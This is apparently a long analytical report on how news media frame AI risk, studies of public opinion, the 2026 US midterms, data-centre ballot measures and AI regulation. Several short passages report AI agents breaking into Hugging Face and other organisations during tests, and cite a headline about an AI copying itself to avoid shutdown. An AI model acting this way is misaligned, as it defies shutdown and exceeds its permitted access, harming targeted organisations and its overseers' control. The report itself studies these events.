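| Frame | Headline | Picture | Main source | What a reader is likely to ask |
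|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science fiction | "Is this the real Terminator?" | A robot with red eyes | A futurist | Could that really happen? |
| Quarrel between billionaires | "Tech titans trade blows over AI doom" | Two chief executives | The head of a rival company | Who gains from this? |
| Safety engineering | "AI copied itself to avoid shutdown in test" | A diagram of the test | The engineer and an outside tester | How often did it happen, and can they fix it? |
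| Labour dispute | "AI firm ignored my warning, says engineer" | The engineer outside the office | The engineer and her lawyer | Did her managers punish her? |

The first version makes an unfamiliar danger easy to picture, but it also encourages readers to treat the test as entertainment. The second shifts the argument to the motives of rich men, which is usually where the charge that warnings are a sales pitch begins, and it may not mention the test until the tenth paragraph. The fourth shows that managers made a decision and could have made a different one, but readers may conclude that better protection for whistleblowers would solve the problem, even though it would not make the system easier to switch off.

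Loss of control is best covered as an engineering story, because the worry is about what a machine does and readers get something they can check. But this approach has its own bias. It can make a problem that nobody knows how to solve sound as fixable as a faulty brake, and it treats specialists, many of whom work for the AI companies, as the main authorities.

### The Hawking headlines of 2014 and 2015

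In 2014 Max Tegmark put together an opinion article with Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell and the Nobel Prize-winning physicist Frank Wilczek. They complained that experts weren't taking the danger of runaway AI seriously, and called AI "potentially the best or worst thing ever to happen to humanity". CNBC's headline was "Artificial intelligence could end mankind: Hawking."

The headline included only half of the claim and one of the four names. It left out Russell, the only AI researcher among them, which made it easier to say, as many people did, that the alarm came from famous men outside the field.

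Joel Achenbach wrote in the *Washington Post* that the spread of worry about AI was "as much a story about media relations as it is about technological change". The Week published a shortened version of his article as *Why top scientists are so worried about intelligent machines*. He had good evidence, since Tegmark had recruited the actors Morgan Freeman and Alan Alda to his institute's board, and Hawking's name got everyone's attention. But campaigners for cancer research recruit actors too, so how a warning reached the newspapers is very weak evidence about whether it is true.

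Achenbach also repeated the AI researchers' joke about overpopulation on Mars. Mars could only fill up slowly, so settlers would have decades to notice and respond. The joke implies a forecast that dangerous AI is just as far off and will arrive just as slowly, which was much easier to repeat than to check. If that forecast were right, it would make sense to leave the problem to later generations. The comparison fails if AI improves quickly, or if the safety problems take decades to solve, as Russell and Tegmark thought they might.

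In *A Difficult Topic*, Nick Bostrom (2015) blamed part of the trouble on people's tendency to "assimilate any complex new idea to a familiar cliché". He added that for "some bizarre reason" they feel they must mention science-fiction novels and films whenever the future of machine intelligence comes up.

Achenbach's article opens by calling Bostrom the world's spookiest philosopher, then describes his thought experiment about a machine that turns everything on Earth, including people, into paper clips. Bostrom meant to show that a system could do terrible harm without hating anyone, but readers remember the paper clips. A humanities scholar interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* praised the "wonderful stories" in Bostrom's and Tegmark's books, but thought that being easy to talk about didn't make something the greatest risk.

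The press also tended to sort people into opposing sides. *Many scientists dismiss the fear of robots* (Sherman, 2015), published in *Fortune*, set Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk against five experts who supposedly thought worries about AI were overblown. It opens with 1950s B movies and mentions a new film in which robots have the answers and humans are the villains. Only three of the five experts rejected the fear of losing control. Of the other two, the economist David Autor was writing about jobs, and the ethicist Deborah Johnson about who is responsible for what a military drone does. A reader could easily have taken Autor's views on employment as evidence against Hawking's worries.

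One of the other three was Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, who said he fundamentally didn't think people would lose control of AI. According to *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), he and Ethan Fast later analysed 30 years of *New York Times* articles on AI and found that concern about a loss of control had grown, as had hope for uses such as health care.

### Whom reporters quote

Much of the research on AI news is about whose views are reported. The Reuters Institute's *An Industry-Led Debate*, from 2018, covers eight months of reporting by six British news outlets. Most articles were about industry products, announcements or other industry concerns, and people from industry were the largest group of sources.

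Zai and colleagues studied one quality paper and one tabloid in each of four countries, the United States, Britain, Germany and Switzerland, from November 2020 to November 2022. Business people and scientists had the most say in the coverage, and journalists themselves supplied much of the commentary. Most stories were about progress or the economy, and ethics came up much less often. Most of the opinions in the stories favoured AI.

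Vicsek and colleagues looked at who was speaking in 208 articles from *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal*, published between July 2021 and June 2022. Three graduate students coded each article for 40 features, including the benefits and costs it mentioned. The articles were generally cautious and mostly about present uses, but they were more positive when the only people discussing an AI tool were those who made or sold it. A reporter could correct this by also interviewing someone who did neither.

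All three studies cover the years before ChatGPT. Tech Policy Press' *Interrogating mainstream reporting on artificial intelligence* later examined *The New York Times* from January to March 2024 and found that 67 per cent of the people the newspaper quoted worked for commercial technology companies. Some company heads warn of extinction, so these people were not necessarily optimists. But their prominence helps to explain why the public debate so often looks like an argument among executives.

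Reporters don't necessarily give the most attention to whoever warns most loudly about AI. In *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*, Carma, a media monitoring firm, describes its study of 12,000 articles from 2025. OpenAI accounted for 22 per cent of the coverage of AI companies, compared with 4 per cent for Anthropic, which presents itself as the more careful of the two.

### How much of the news is about extinction

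The best count comes from *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), which collected 42,853 English-language articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. It used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to pick out the 16,312 articles that reported a harm or possible harm, summarise each harm and sort the summaries into categories. Many of these articles mentioned more than one kind of harm.

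| Kind of harm | Examples | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Lost jobs, election lies | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy, discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance, lower self-worth | 14.2% |
| Unsafe content | Child abuse images, weapons instructions | 8.3% |
| Existential | Extinction, loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | Energy and water use | 1.9% |

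Economic harms, such as lost jobs, appeared in about 25 per cent of these articles, three and a half times as many as existential harms. Extinction or loss of control appeared in less than 3 per cent of all the AI articles in the collection.

Only 38 per cent of the articles reported any harm, so Jensen Huang's complaint in January 2026 that "90% of the messaging" is about doom doesn't match the news of the preceding years. He may have meant podcasts and speeches, and coverage may have become more negative since 2024, but it would have had to change a great deal to match his figure.

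The percentages are rough. Allaham and colleagues checked the model's sorting against 1,060 summaries they had sorted by hand, and found that it had put about 15 per cent in a plainly wrong category. They also missed most articles behind paywalls. Correcting errors of that size could move existential risk up or down a place in the table, but could hardly make it the main subject of AI news.

Right-leaning and left-leaning outlets also emphasise different AI risks. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk in 9.1 per cent of their articles on harms, and left-leaning ones in 6.8 per cent. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), by the same team, examined 7,893 American articles more closely. When right-leaning outlets wrote about unsafe AI systems, they tended to mean machines that might wipe out humanity, while left-leaning outlets tended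 to mean chatbots with weak safeguards. On misuse, right-leaning outlets worried about officials making AI "woke", and left-leaning ones about AI spreading far-right conspiracy theories. Two people who say they are worried about AI safety may therefore have read about different risks.

João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023. The newspapers often compared AI with nuclear weapons or climate change, and presented its arrival as unavoidable but its effects as uncertain. They think the usual complaint about hype misses this. In the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, Magalhães argues that journalists served the big technology companies by making AI seem inevitable, and should have given more space to people who want to resist it. His call for more space is a political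 preference, but a reader who believes that nobody can stop AI has less reason to care whether a warning about it is true.

### Experiments with words and messages

Critics often blame fear of AI on language that makes software sound human, such as saying that a program "thinks" or "decides". *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 815 Americans recruited online between January and May 2026. Each person answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of news and other material. Some read articles that described AI in human terms, while others read the same articles with those terms edited out.

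The difference in wording had little or no effect on whether people thought humans might lose control of AI, whether it would replace workers, or whether it was good for society. But 97 of the participants read a different packet, which Hou and colleagues called "Doomsday", with articles about catastrophic risks and other grave harms from AI. Their views changed substantially, and they also began to describe AI in more human terms, which suggests that such language may be a result of alarm as well as a possible cause.

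What an article argues seems to affect readers much more than whether the writer uses the word "thinks". Hou and colleagues caution that small effects could build up over years of reading, which a session of about 40 minutes can't measure.

People who want the public to act on AI risk have drawn a different lesson, which is to talk less about extinction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans over two days in October 2025. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. Each person was shown four random messages 15 times and had to pick the most and least compelling each time, which prevented them from calling every message important.

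Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Existential risk came last overall, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of the six. Messages that named a concrete risk did better than those that appealed to a consensus or told a vivid story.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations. People avoid thinking about death, underestimate how fast exponential growth proceeds, and ignore dangers they can't connect with their own lives. All three are plausible, but the test couldn't tell them apart or rule out that respondents considered the argument and found it unconvincing. It also measured which messages people preferred, not whether they would sign a petition or ring a politician. Those preferences may not lead to political action. In the team's focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected their own with politics, and thought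 it was up to them to retrain.

### An evening at Harvard

A short message may be a poor way to test an argument with several steps. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He spoke for about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments gathered from colleagues, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

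*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers 89 audience members gave before and after the event. Kestin and Soares adapted the question about extinction or disempowerment that AI researchers answered in 2023, and told people to assume that developers carried on largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 50 to 70 per cent.

The median can exaggerate the change because people chose between ranges such as 40 to 60 per cent, so it could only move by a whole range at a time. The mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Fifty-four people gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one and 6 gave a lower one.

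People who knew least about the subject were the most likely to change their estimates. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. The experts may have recognised weaknesses that the newcomers missed, or they may have already heard the arguments and adjusted their estimates. Only two experts lowered their estimates, too few to show which explanation is right.

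The audience was also unusual, because everyone had chosen to attend an event about a book with that title, and 93 per cent already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Their first estimate of the risk was ten times the researchers' median of 5 per cent. About half of the roughly 180 people present are missing from the comparison, and those who stayed to fill in the second form may have liked the talk more. No comparison group heard a different speaker, and one of the two people reporting the results gave the talk. The event does show that some people take the case more seriously after hearing it at length, with objections, but it doesn't show how an audience of sceptics would respond.

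These tests provide little evidence about who should deliver a warning, because none compared the same words from different speakers, such as an engineer, a chief executive and a priest. They also didn't measure whether the changes lasted a month.

Evidence about officials is scarcer still. A legislator also listens to aides, lobbyists and party leaders, and may become more worried without changing her vote. Officials and the press can also influence each other. Trump, for example, made news when he called the fear a hoax.

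### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

In June 2023 the journal *Nature* ran an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A week later *The Washington Post* quoted critics who thought claims about existential risk sounded "closer to a religion than research". *Big bang, low bar* discusses both as examples of writers pushing the subject aside.

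The critics' concern is reasonable, because a regulator who spends the year on superintelligence has less time for faulty face-matching software. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) adds that talk of distant dangers can help companies avoid pressing questions about copyright and surveillance. On this view, academics who warn of extinction may help those companies without intending to.

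*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into two steps. The first is that talk of existential risk increases investment in AI and the prominence of technology executives, among other effects. The second is that these effects distract from present harms. Either step could be wrong. Executives might be prominent simply because they run very large companies, and investment in AI doesn't by itself stop a court from enforcing a privacy law.

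Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about AI's existential risks makes people less concerned about its present harms. Between February and June 2024, they ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people, most of them American and 1,500 British. One group read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in style wouldn't affect the answers.

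In the first and third experiments, the headlines about extinction raised people's average rating of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 and 0.25 points on a five-point scale. This is equivalent to about one in four readers raising their rating by one point and the rest not changing theirs.

If the headlines were distracting people, ratings of present harms should have fallen. In the first experiment, the rating of AI's ability to cause present harms rose by 0.18 points. In the second, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which gave the critics some support. But Hoes and Gilardi were testing 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, enough for chance alone to produce three or four apparent effects. After they corrected for this, the result fell just short of the usual standard of evidence, and the drop disappeared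 when they repeated the question with 4,800 new people.

This is good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people forget about bias and lost jobs. Participants considered present harms more likely than existential ones and more within AI's abilities. Oddly, they rated the impact of the two about equally, even though existential harms could include the death of everyone. A scale that stops at ten may leave no room for the difference, or participants may not have taken the question literally.

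Hoes herself called the worry "sci-fi doom" when she announced the result online, according to *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*. This wording makes it harder to suspect that she wanted to defend people who fear extinction. It also shows how readily the science-fiction frame comes to mind, even for someone who studies framing.

As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes, the experiments can't settle what happens in institutions, where funding, expertise and regulators' attention might shift even if readers' concerns don't. Newspapers have limited space and ministries have limited staff, so attention to one risk could displace attention to another. For newspapers, the count by Allaham and colleagues is reassuring, since stories about present harms far outnumbered those about extinction when the critics were most worried. The extinction stories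 may have reduced coverage of present harms, but they did not crowd it out. The University of Zurich quotes Gilardi as saying that public discourse "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

### Does coverage lead opinion or follow experience?

It is hard to tell whether news coverage created public worry about AI. People who mostly read about jobs and misinformation fear those more than extinction, but they would do so anyway if they were losing work and seeing fake videos. American concern about AI jumped between 2022 and 2023, when newspaper coverage soared, but that was also when millions of people first used ChatGPT.

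Trippenbach and colleagues offer one clue from online search data. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low even after the pause letter and the one-sentence statement of 2023, despite the enormous publicity both received. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when they rose after newspapers reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had been confiding in ChatGPT.

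So a single story can send people looking for answers even when a great deal of other coverage leaves them unmoved. Most of those who searched knew of the death in the Raine family only from the news, but many had children or remembered being a lonely teenager. The story seems to have moved them by connecting with their own experience. Searches are a crude measure of worry, though, because people may worry about something without looking it up, and they look up plenty of things that don't worry them.

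A better study would follow the same people for a year or two and record what they read, how they use AI and what happens to them at work. If their views changed after a run of alarming stories but before anything happened to them, the change was probably caused by coverage, rather than by experience, as it probably would be if it came after a layoff or a scam.

News coverage probably affects the three worries differently. Workers can see for themselves whether their employer has replaced the translators, and victims of voice-cloning fraud know about it firsthand. Hardly anyone has direct experience of AI escaping human control. Nearly everyone learned of even a real incident, the break-in at Hugging Face, from the news, and whether they saw it as a safety failure, a film plot or a publicity stunt depended a good deal on who reported it.

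## How public worry does and does not reach decisions

On 3 November 2026 Americans voted in 41 local contests about data centres, the buildings full of computers that AI runs on. Bonatesta (2026) reports in *Voters favored limiting data center development* that supporters of limits won 40 of them. None of the contests was about whether companies should build superintelligence.

A worry usually has to pass through five steps before it changes a decision:

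1. People hold the view.
2. It matters enough to affect how they vote or what they do. Political scientists call this salience.
3. Somebody organises them around a demand, such as a law or a ban.
4. The demand reaches someone with the authority to grant it.
5. It survives pressure from people who want the opposite.

Most polls that find Americans worried about AI measure only the first step. Worry about jobs tends to stop at the third step, because campaigners have no agreed demand. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, met young union members who feared for the careers they were just starting. When a moderator asked him how policymakers could respond, he said, "I don't think we have a robust policy response set of answers yet" (Mills 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

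Worries about AI's present harms get furthest, because an official can act on them by banning a particular building or product. Many people say they worry about losing control of AI, but few seem to vote on it, so this worry tends not to reach officials through elections. It has sometimes reached them through experts and company staff.

### How much AI mattered in the midterms

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Polls differ widely on how much AI affected the result.

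Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, told a *Newsweek* webinar that only 1 per cent of voters named AI as what drove their vote, fewer than chose any other option. But Boston 25 News' *Inflation, tariffs and a voter revolt* (2026) reports that about a quarter of the more than 100,000 voters in the AP Voter Poll called AI a "crucial" factor. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* cites an NBC exit poll in which 23 per cent called data centres crucial and another 33 per cent called them a "major" factor. NBC was one of the AP poll's sponsors, so the two results may not be independent.

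Cygnal seems to have made people choose a single issue, while the other polls let them rate each factor separately. A voter whose electricity bill has doubled might name the cost of living as her main issue and also call data centres crucial, so the 1 per cent probably understates the effect of AI. The 56 per cent probably overstates it, because voters could call as many factors major as they liked. About nine in ten said the cost of living was crucial or major.

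Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* describes the NBC question as covering both AI and data centres. It also quotes an investment analyst, Aidan Yao, who thought the elections looked more like a referendum on AI than on Trump. That is hard to believe, because about four in ten voters called the economy the most important issue and about three in ten chose the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reports that 84 per cent of registered voters had told Pew a month earlier that the economy was very important to their vote.

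AI may still have helped the Democrats a little. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* describes an August survey of 1,000 adults, which found that opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after allowing for party and ideology. But some people may have chosen their candidate first and then adopted the candidate's view of data centres.

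New data centres were a low-salience issue for Republican voters. Most opposed having one in their area, but they still voted mainly for Republicans, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026).

Voters also need a party that offers what they want. In July, 51 per cent of Americans said they agreed with neither party on AI policy, according to Pew Research Center (2026). In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), a survey published in May, only 6 per cent of senior congressional staff expected AI or data centres to be among the three issues that would matter most to voters. By August, candidates in both parties were hurrying to distance themselves from data centres, according to Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026). The staff had either misjudged the voters or failed to foresee how fast local protests would spread.

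### What the data-centre votes achieved

A data centre is much easier to fight than an AI model because it has a fixed location and needs permission from people who live nearby. In Trenton, Ohio, Barry Blankenship started a group after developers proposed two projects near his home. In that city, 80 per cent of voters backed a ban on data centres above 25 megawatts, according to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). A statewide coalition of lawyers and residents helped more than a dozen communities draft their ballot measures.

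Sorting Bonatesta's list by what each vote did gives these totals:

| What opponents of data centres won | Contests |
|---|---|
| Partial bans, such as on large sites only | 12 |
| Full bans | 5 |
| Six-month pauses | 3 |
| Zoning rules | 2 |
| A vote of residents before certain projects | 2 |
| Financial guarantees from developers | 1 |
| Defeat of a proposal that would have helped a particular site or project | 6 |
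| Non-binding votes | 9 |

Nearly a quarter of the victories are therefore not binding. WVXU reports that many projects with permits will also go ahead. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) explains that state law often protects approvals that developers already have, and that the new limits could raise rents at existing data centres by reducing competition. Some of the companies that annoyed voters may therefore profit from the limits.

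The worries behind these votes were mostly about present harms. When the survey researchers asked people to explain their opposition in their own words, 28 per cent mentioned the environment, 15 per cent the quality of life and 10 per cent utility bills. Another 13 per cent expressed broad distrust of AI and the industry. In Buchanan's focus groups, people called data centres "soulless" buildings where nobody works. When someone explained that the buildings also supported services such as Netflix, participants replied that those already seemed to work fine.

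In Texas, public subsidies were part of the dispute. James Talarico, who won the state's open Senate seat, wanted to end a sales-tax exemption for data centres. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) cites an estimate that the exemption's cost is approaching $3.3 billion. Voters angry about the exemption may have no view about superintelligence.

Governor Greg Abbott had said Texas would be the "epicenter of AI development", but in 2026 he promised to stop issuing permits for data centres. The advocacy group Public Citizen then found that the state was still issuing some. According to Nazzaro and Frazin, Abbott lost to Gina Hinojosa, who said his pause was "in name only" and promised a real one. Voters may not have trusted his late change of position, or the national swing against Republicans may have beaten him whatever he said. PBS News' *Opposition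 to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats who took a hard line on data centres also won the governorships of Ohio and Georgia.

Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) argues against treating these local votes as support for a national ban. About half of the measures were in Ohio, and some only required extra approval. This is a good argument about what the voters meant. The libertarian think tank accepts a town's right to refuse a data centre, but points out that companies can build elsewhere, and that Google has announced a $15 billion expansion in Malaysia. For the same reason, local bans do little about loss of control, since a model trained in Malaysia would be just as dangerous to Ohio. Only limits across much of the world would slow the training of powerful models. Five companies alone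 expect to put more than $700 billion into American data centres, according to PBS News' *Data center controversies have transformed midterms* (2026).

### What the political money bought

Two networks of political committees fought over AI in 2026. Leading the Future wants light federal rules, and its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First wants stricter oversight. It had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Voters who want AI to slow down therefore depend heavily on money from an AI company.

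Public First spent more than $63 million and Leading the Future at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Ten of Public First's 17 congressional candidates won, compared with 41 of the 48 that Leading the Future backed. Many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats and would probably have won anyway, so its higher win rate doesn't show that it spent its money better.

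The industry's most famous victory was over Alex Bores, the lawmaker behind New York's AI safety law, who lost a Democratic primary for Congress in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, less than the $15 million Public First spent supporting him, though Bores later blamed "oligarchs" for his loss. The victory also cost the industry's side future donations. Brockman cancelled a planned donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested, and another large donor, Ron Conway, said he would not give again.

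Both networks largely stayed out of the general election. They spent $50.7 million on the primaries and put only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general-election races, according to a count by the news site The Intercept, cited in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). The industry's side also seems to have doubted that praising AI would win votes. One of its first advertisements called a Texas candidate a "Trump conservative" and mentioned American technology investment but not AI (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*).

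Companies also pay lobbyists to talk to officials between elections. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before. Meta spent more than $24 million that year, though that total covers every subject it lobbies on. These sums are small compared with the election spending, but a lobbyist can discuss the wording of a clause that few voters have heard of.

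Neither kind of spending guarantees that a politician will do what the donors want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and came out in favour of state AI rules that its donors oppose. But the network doesn't need the support of every politician it helps. A federal law has to get through both houses and past the president, and most need 60 votes in the Senate, so a network that wants no new law can succeed with only a minority of legislators on its side.

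### Whose preferences does policy follow?

"Testing Theories of American Politics" (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, is the best-known study of whose wishes American policy follows. They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about proposed national policy changes and checked whether the government made each change within four years. For each proposal, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and among people richer than 90% of the population, and recorded which side the main interest groups took.

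When Gilens and Page considered all three influences together, the middle group's wishes had almost no effect of their own, while those of the affluent and the interest groups had a substantial effect. The middle group's support seemed to make a difference only when it was considered alone. The government made a change 18 per cent of the time when about one in five affluent people favoured it, and 45 per cent of the time when four in five did.

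The main criticism is that middle-income and affluent people usually want the same things, which makes it hard to tell whose wishes the government is following. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien reanalysed the same data and found that majorities of the two groups agreed on about 90 per cent of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent had a small advantage, getting their way 53 per cent of the time compared with 47 per cent for the middle-income group. Gilens and Page can reply that people who get what they want only because richer people happen to agree have little power of their own.

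Both sides can accept another of the study's findings, which may matter more for AI. Even when four in five Americans wanted a change, they got it only about 43 per cent of the time. American government makes change difficult, whoever wants it. Federal law places few limits on how powerful an AI company's model may be, so delay helps the companies. But the same difficulty works against the industry if it wants a new law.

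### The attempts to override state AI laws

The industry was in that position in 2025. In May the House passed a budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed with the clause's main supporter, Senator Ted Cruz, to shorten the period to five years. She then backed out because she thought the clause would still let technology companies exploit children and artists. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) records.

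The clause was removed mainly because of worries about present harms, especially to children, and because states wanted to keep their powers. Worries about loss of control played little part. Governors and state attorneys general had organised against the clause, so the opposition already included people with authority. Senators also agreed less than the margin suggests, because once the compromise had collapsed they gained nothing by defending the clause, and Cruz himself voted to remove it.

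Republican leaders tried again that November to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). They failed, and in December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also put at risk some of the broadband money for states with "onerous" AI laws. In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House drafted a bill to preempt state laws for three years (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*), and 203 state lawmakers signed a letter against it. The pair introduced a narrower bill in July. Two weeks after the midterms, the Democrat, Lori Trahan, published a new outline that would keep stricter state laws in force.

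By the end of November, Congress had not overridden any state's AI laws, but the administration had weakened state rules without Congress. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a milder law in May, while Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department were suing over the original act, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

In Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed a law that would have made the largest AI developers publish safety plans and report incidents. A House committee approved it without dissent. The White House then stopped the bill in the state Senate with a letter to the Senate's leader calling it "an unfixable bill" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). In June Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a primary with 69.5 per cent of the vote, so his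 voters evidently didn't hold the bill against him.

The industry has a reasonable case for a single national rule. Matt Schruers, who runs a technology trade group, points out that some states require websites to check users' ages but also restrict the personal information that would let them do it. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports his argument that small companies suffer most from such conflicts. Fiefia, his opponent in the debate, would leave children's safety and fraud to the states but agrees that catastrophic risks crossing state lines are a federal matter. Loss of control would be one of those risks. The dispute is over what happens while Congress has no such law, and Fiefia objected to a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

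The new Democratic majorities have promised hearings and subpoenas, but disputes over which committee should handle AI could delay their response to public worry. Hakeem Jeffries, the expected Speaker, had not ruled out a special House panel on AI. In November, Lau and colleagues report, some incoming committee leaders lobbied against the panel to protect their own jurisdiction.

### California, New York and Illinois

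California has already written the fear of losing control of AI into law. In September 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and protects employees who warn of dangers. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades its developer's control.

Voters did not force this on Newsom. A year earlier, he had vetoed a stricter bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, which technology companies had fought hard. Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice, and they recommended openness and incident reports. Wiener's second bill followed much of that advice, and Anthropic endorsed the bill. Public worry influenced the decision because experts turned it into recommendations that a governor could accept, and because Wiener dropped the parts of his first bill that companies disliked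 most.

New York's law had a similar history. The legislature passed Bores's bill in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. Companies had lobbied against the original version. Polls in both states showed public support for safety rules. That support probably made signing easier, but it hadn't prevented the California veto.

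In Illinois the worry was about present harms. In August 2025 Governor JB Pritzker signed a ban on using AI to provide therapy in place of a licensed professional. News reports of chatbots giving dangerous advice had helped build support for the ban. The state's social workers also backed it, both to protect patients and to defend their profession. Another Illinois law forbids employers to use AI in ways that discriminate against workers, but it doesn't stop employers from replacing workers with AI.

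### Do incidents persuade leaders more than polls do?

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. On 18 August, the company announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. After finding that its own models had broken into outside organisations during tests, Anthropic stopped some cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks. In September, after more incidents, OpenAI announced a wider pause.

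Public concern about AI had been high since 2023, but no leading company stopped training in response. The timing suggests that company leaders respond far more to incidents than to polls. This isn't necessarily out of contempt for the public, since engineers can learn from an incident which safeguard failed, but can learn from a poll only that people are uneasy. An incident can also expose a company to lawsuits from whoever its software attacked.

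But the first pauses lasted only weeks, and the companies themselves decided when to resume. An incident may also persuade leaders only to fix one safeguard, when the public wants AI development as a whole to slow down. Learning from incidents is a safe way to deal with loss of control only if small failures come well before large ones, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to.

On 29 September, about two weeks after calling fears about AI a hoax, Trump signed an accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. The Associated Press reported that Trump described it as a way for the companies to police themselves.

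The accord was mainly about the safety of powerful systems, not jobs or electricity. The summer's incidents and company leaders' calls for a slower pace probably did more than polls to bring it about, since poll results had been much the same for years. But the election was five weeks away and AI had become a liability for Trump, so public opinion may have persuaded him to sign something. Most Americans had told Quinnipiac that companies should have to meet independent standards. The accord provided an auditor but did not require companies to meet such standards.

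### Should campaigners talk about extinction?

People who want to slow AI disagree about how to get through these steps. Some would build a broad coalition around jobs, children and electricity bills. Brendan Steinhauser, a former Republican campaign manager who now runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said that data centres stand for people's fears of losing their livelihoods to AI, as well as for rising energy prices and the influence of "Big Tech oligarchs". Jobs came first and extinction last in Trippenbach and colleagues' message tests, which supports this approach.

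A broad coalition is good at winning votes, but the measures it wins may not address the most serious risks. A cap of 25 megawatts in an Ohio town and a rule about children's chatbots would leave a company free to train a superintelligence somewhere else. Nick Penniman, founder of the political reform group Issue One, told the *Newsweek* webinar that he understood the idea of starting with children, but that time was short and campaigners needed to "go big". He wants a federal agency that could evaluate AI systems before companies release them. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, said at the same event that existing liability law could deal with some particular harms but not with existential risk.

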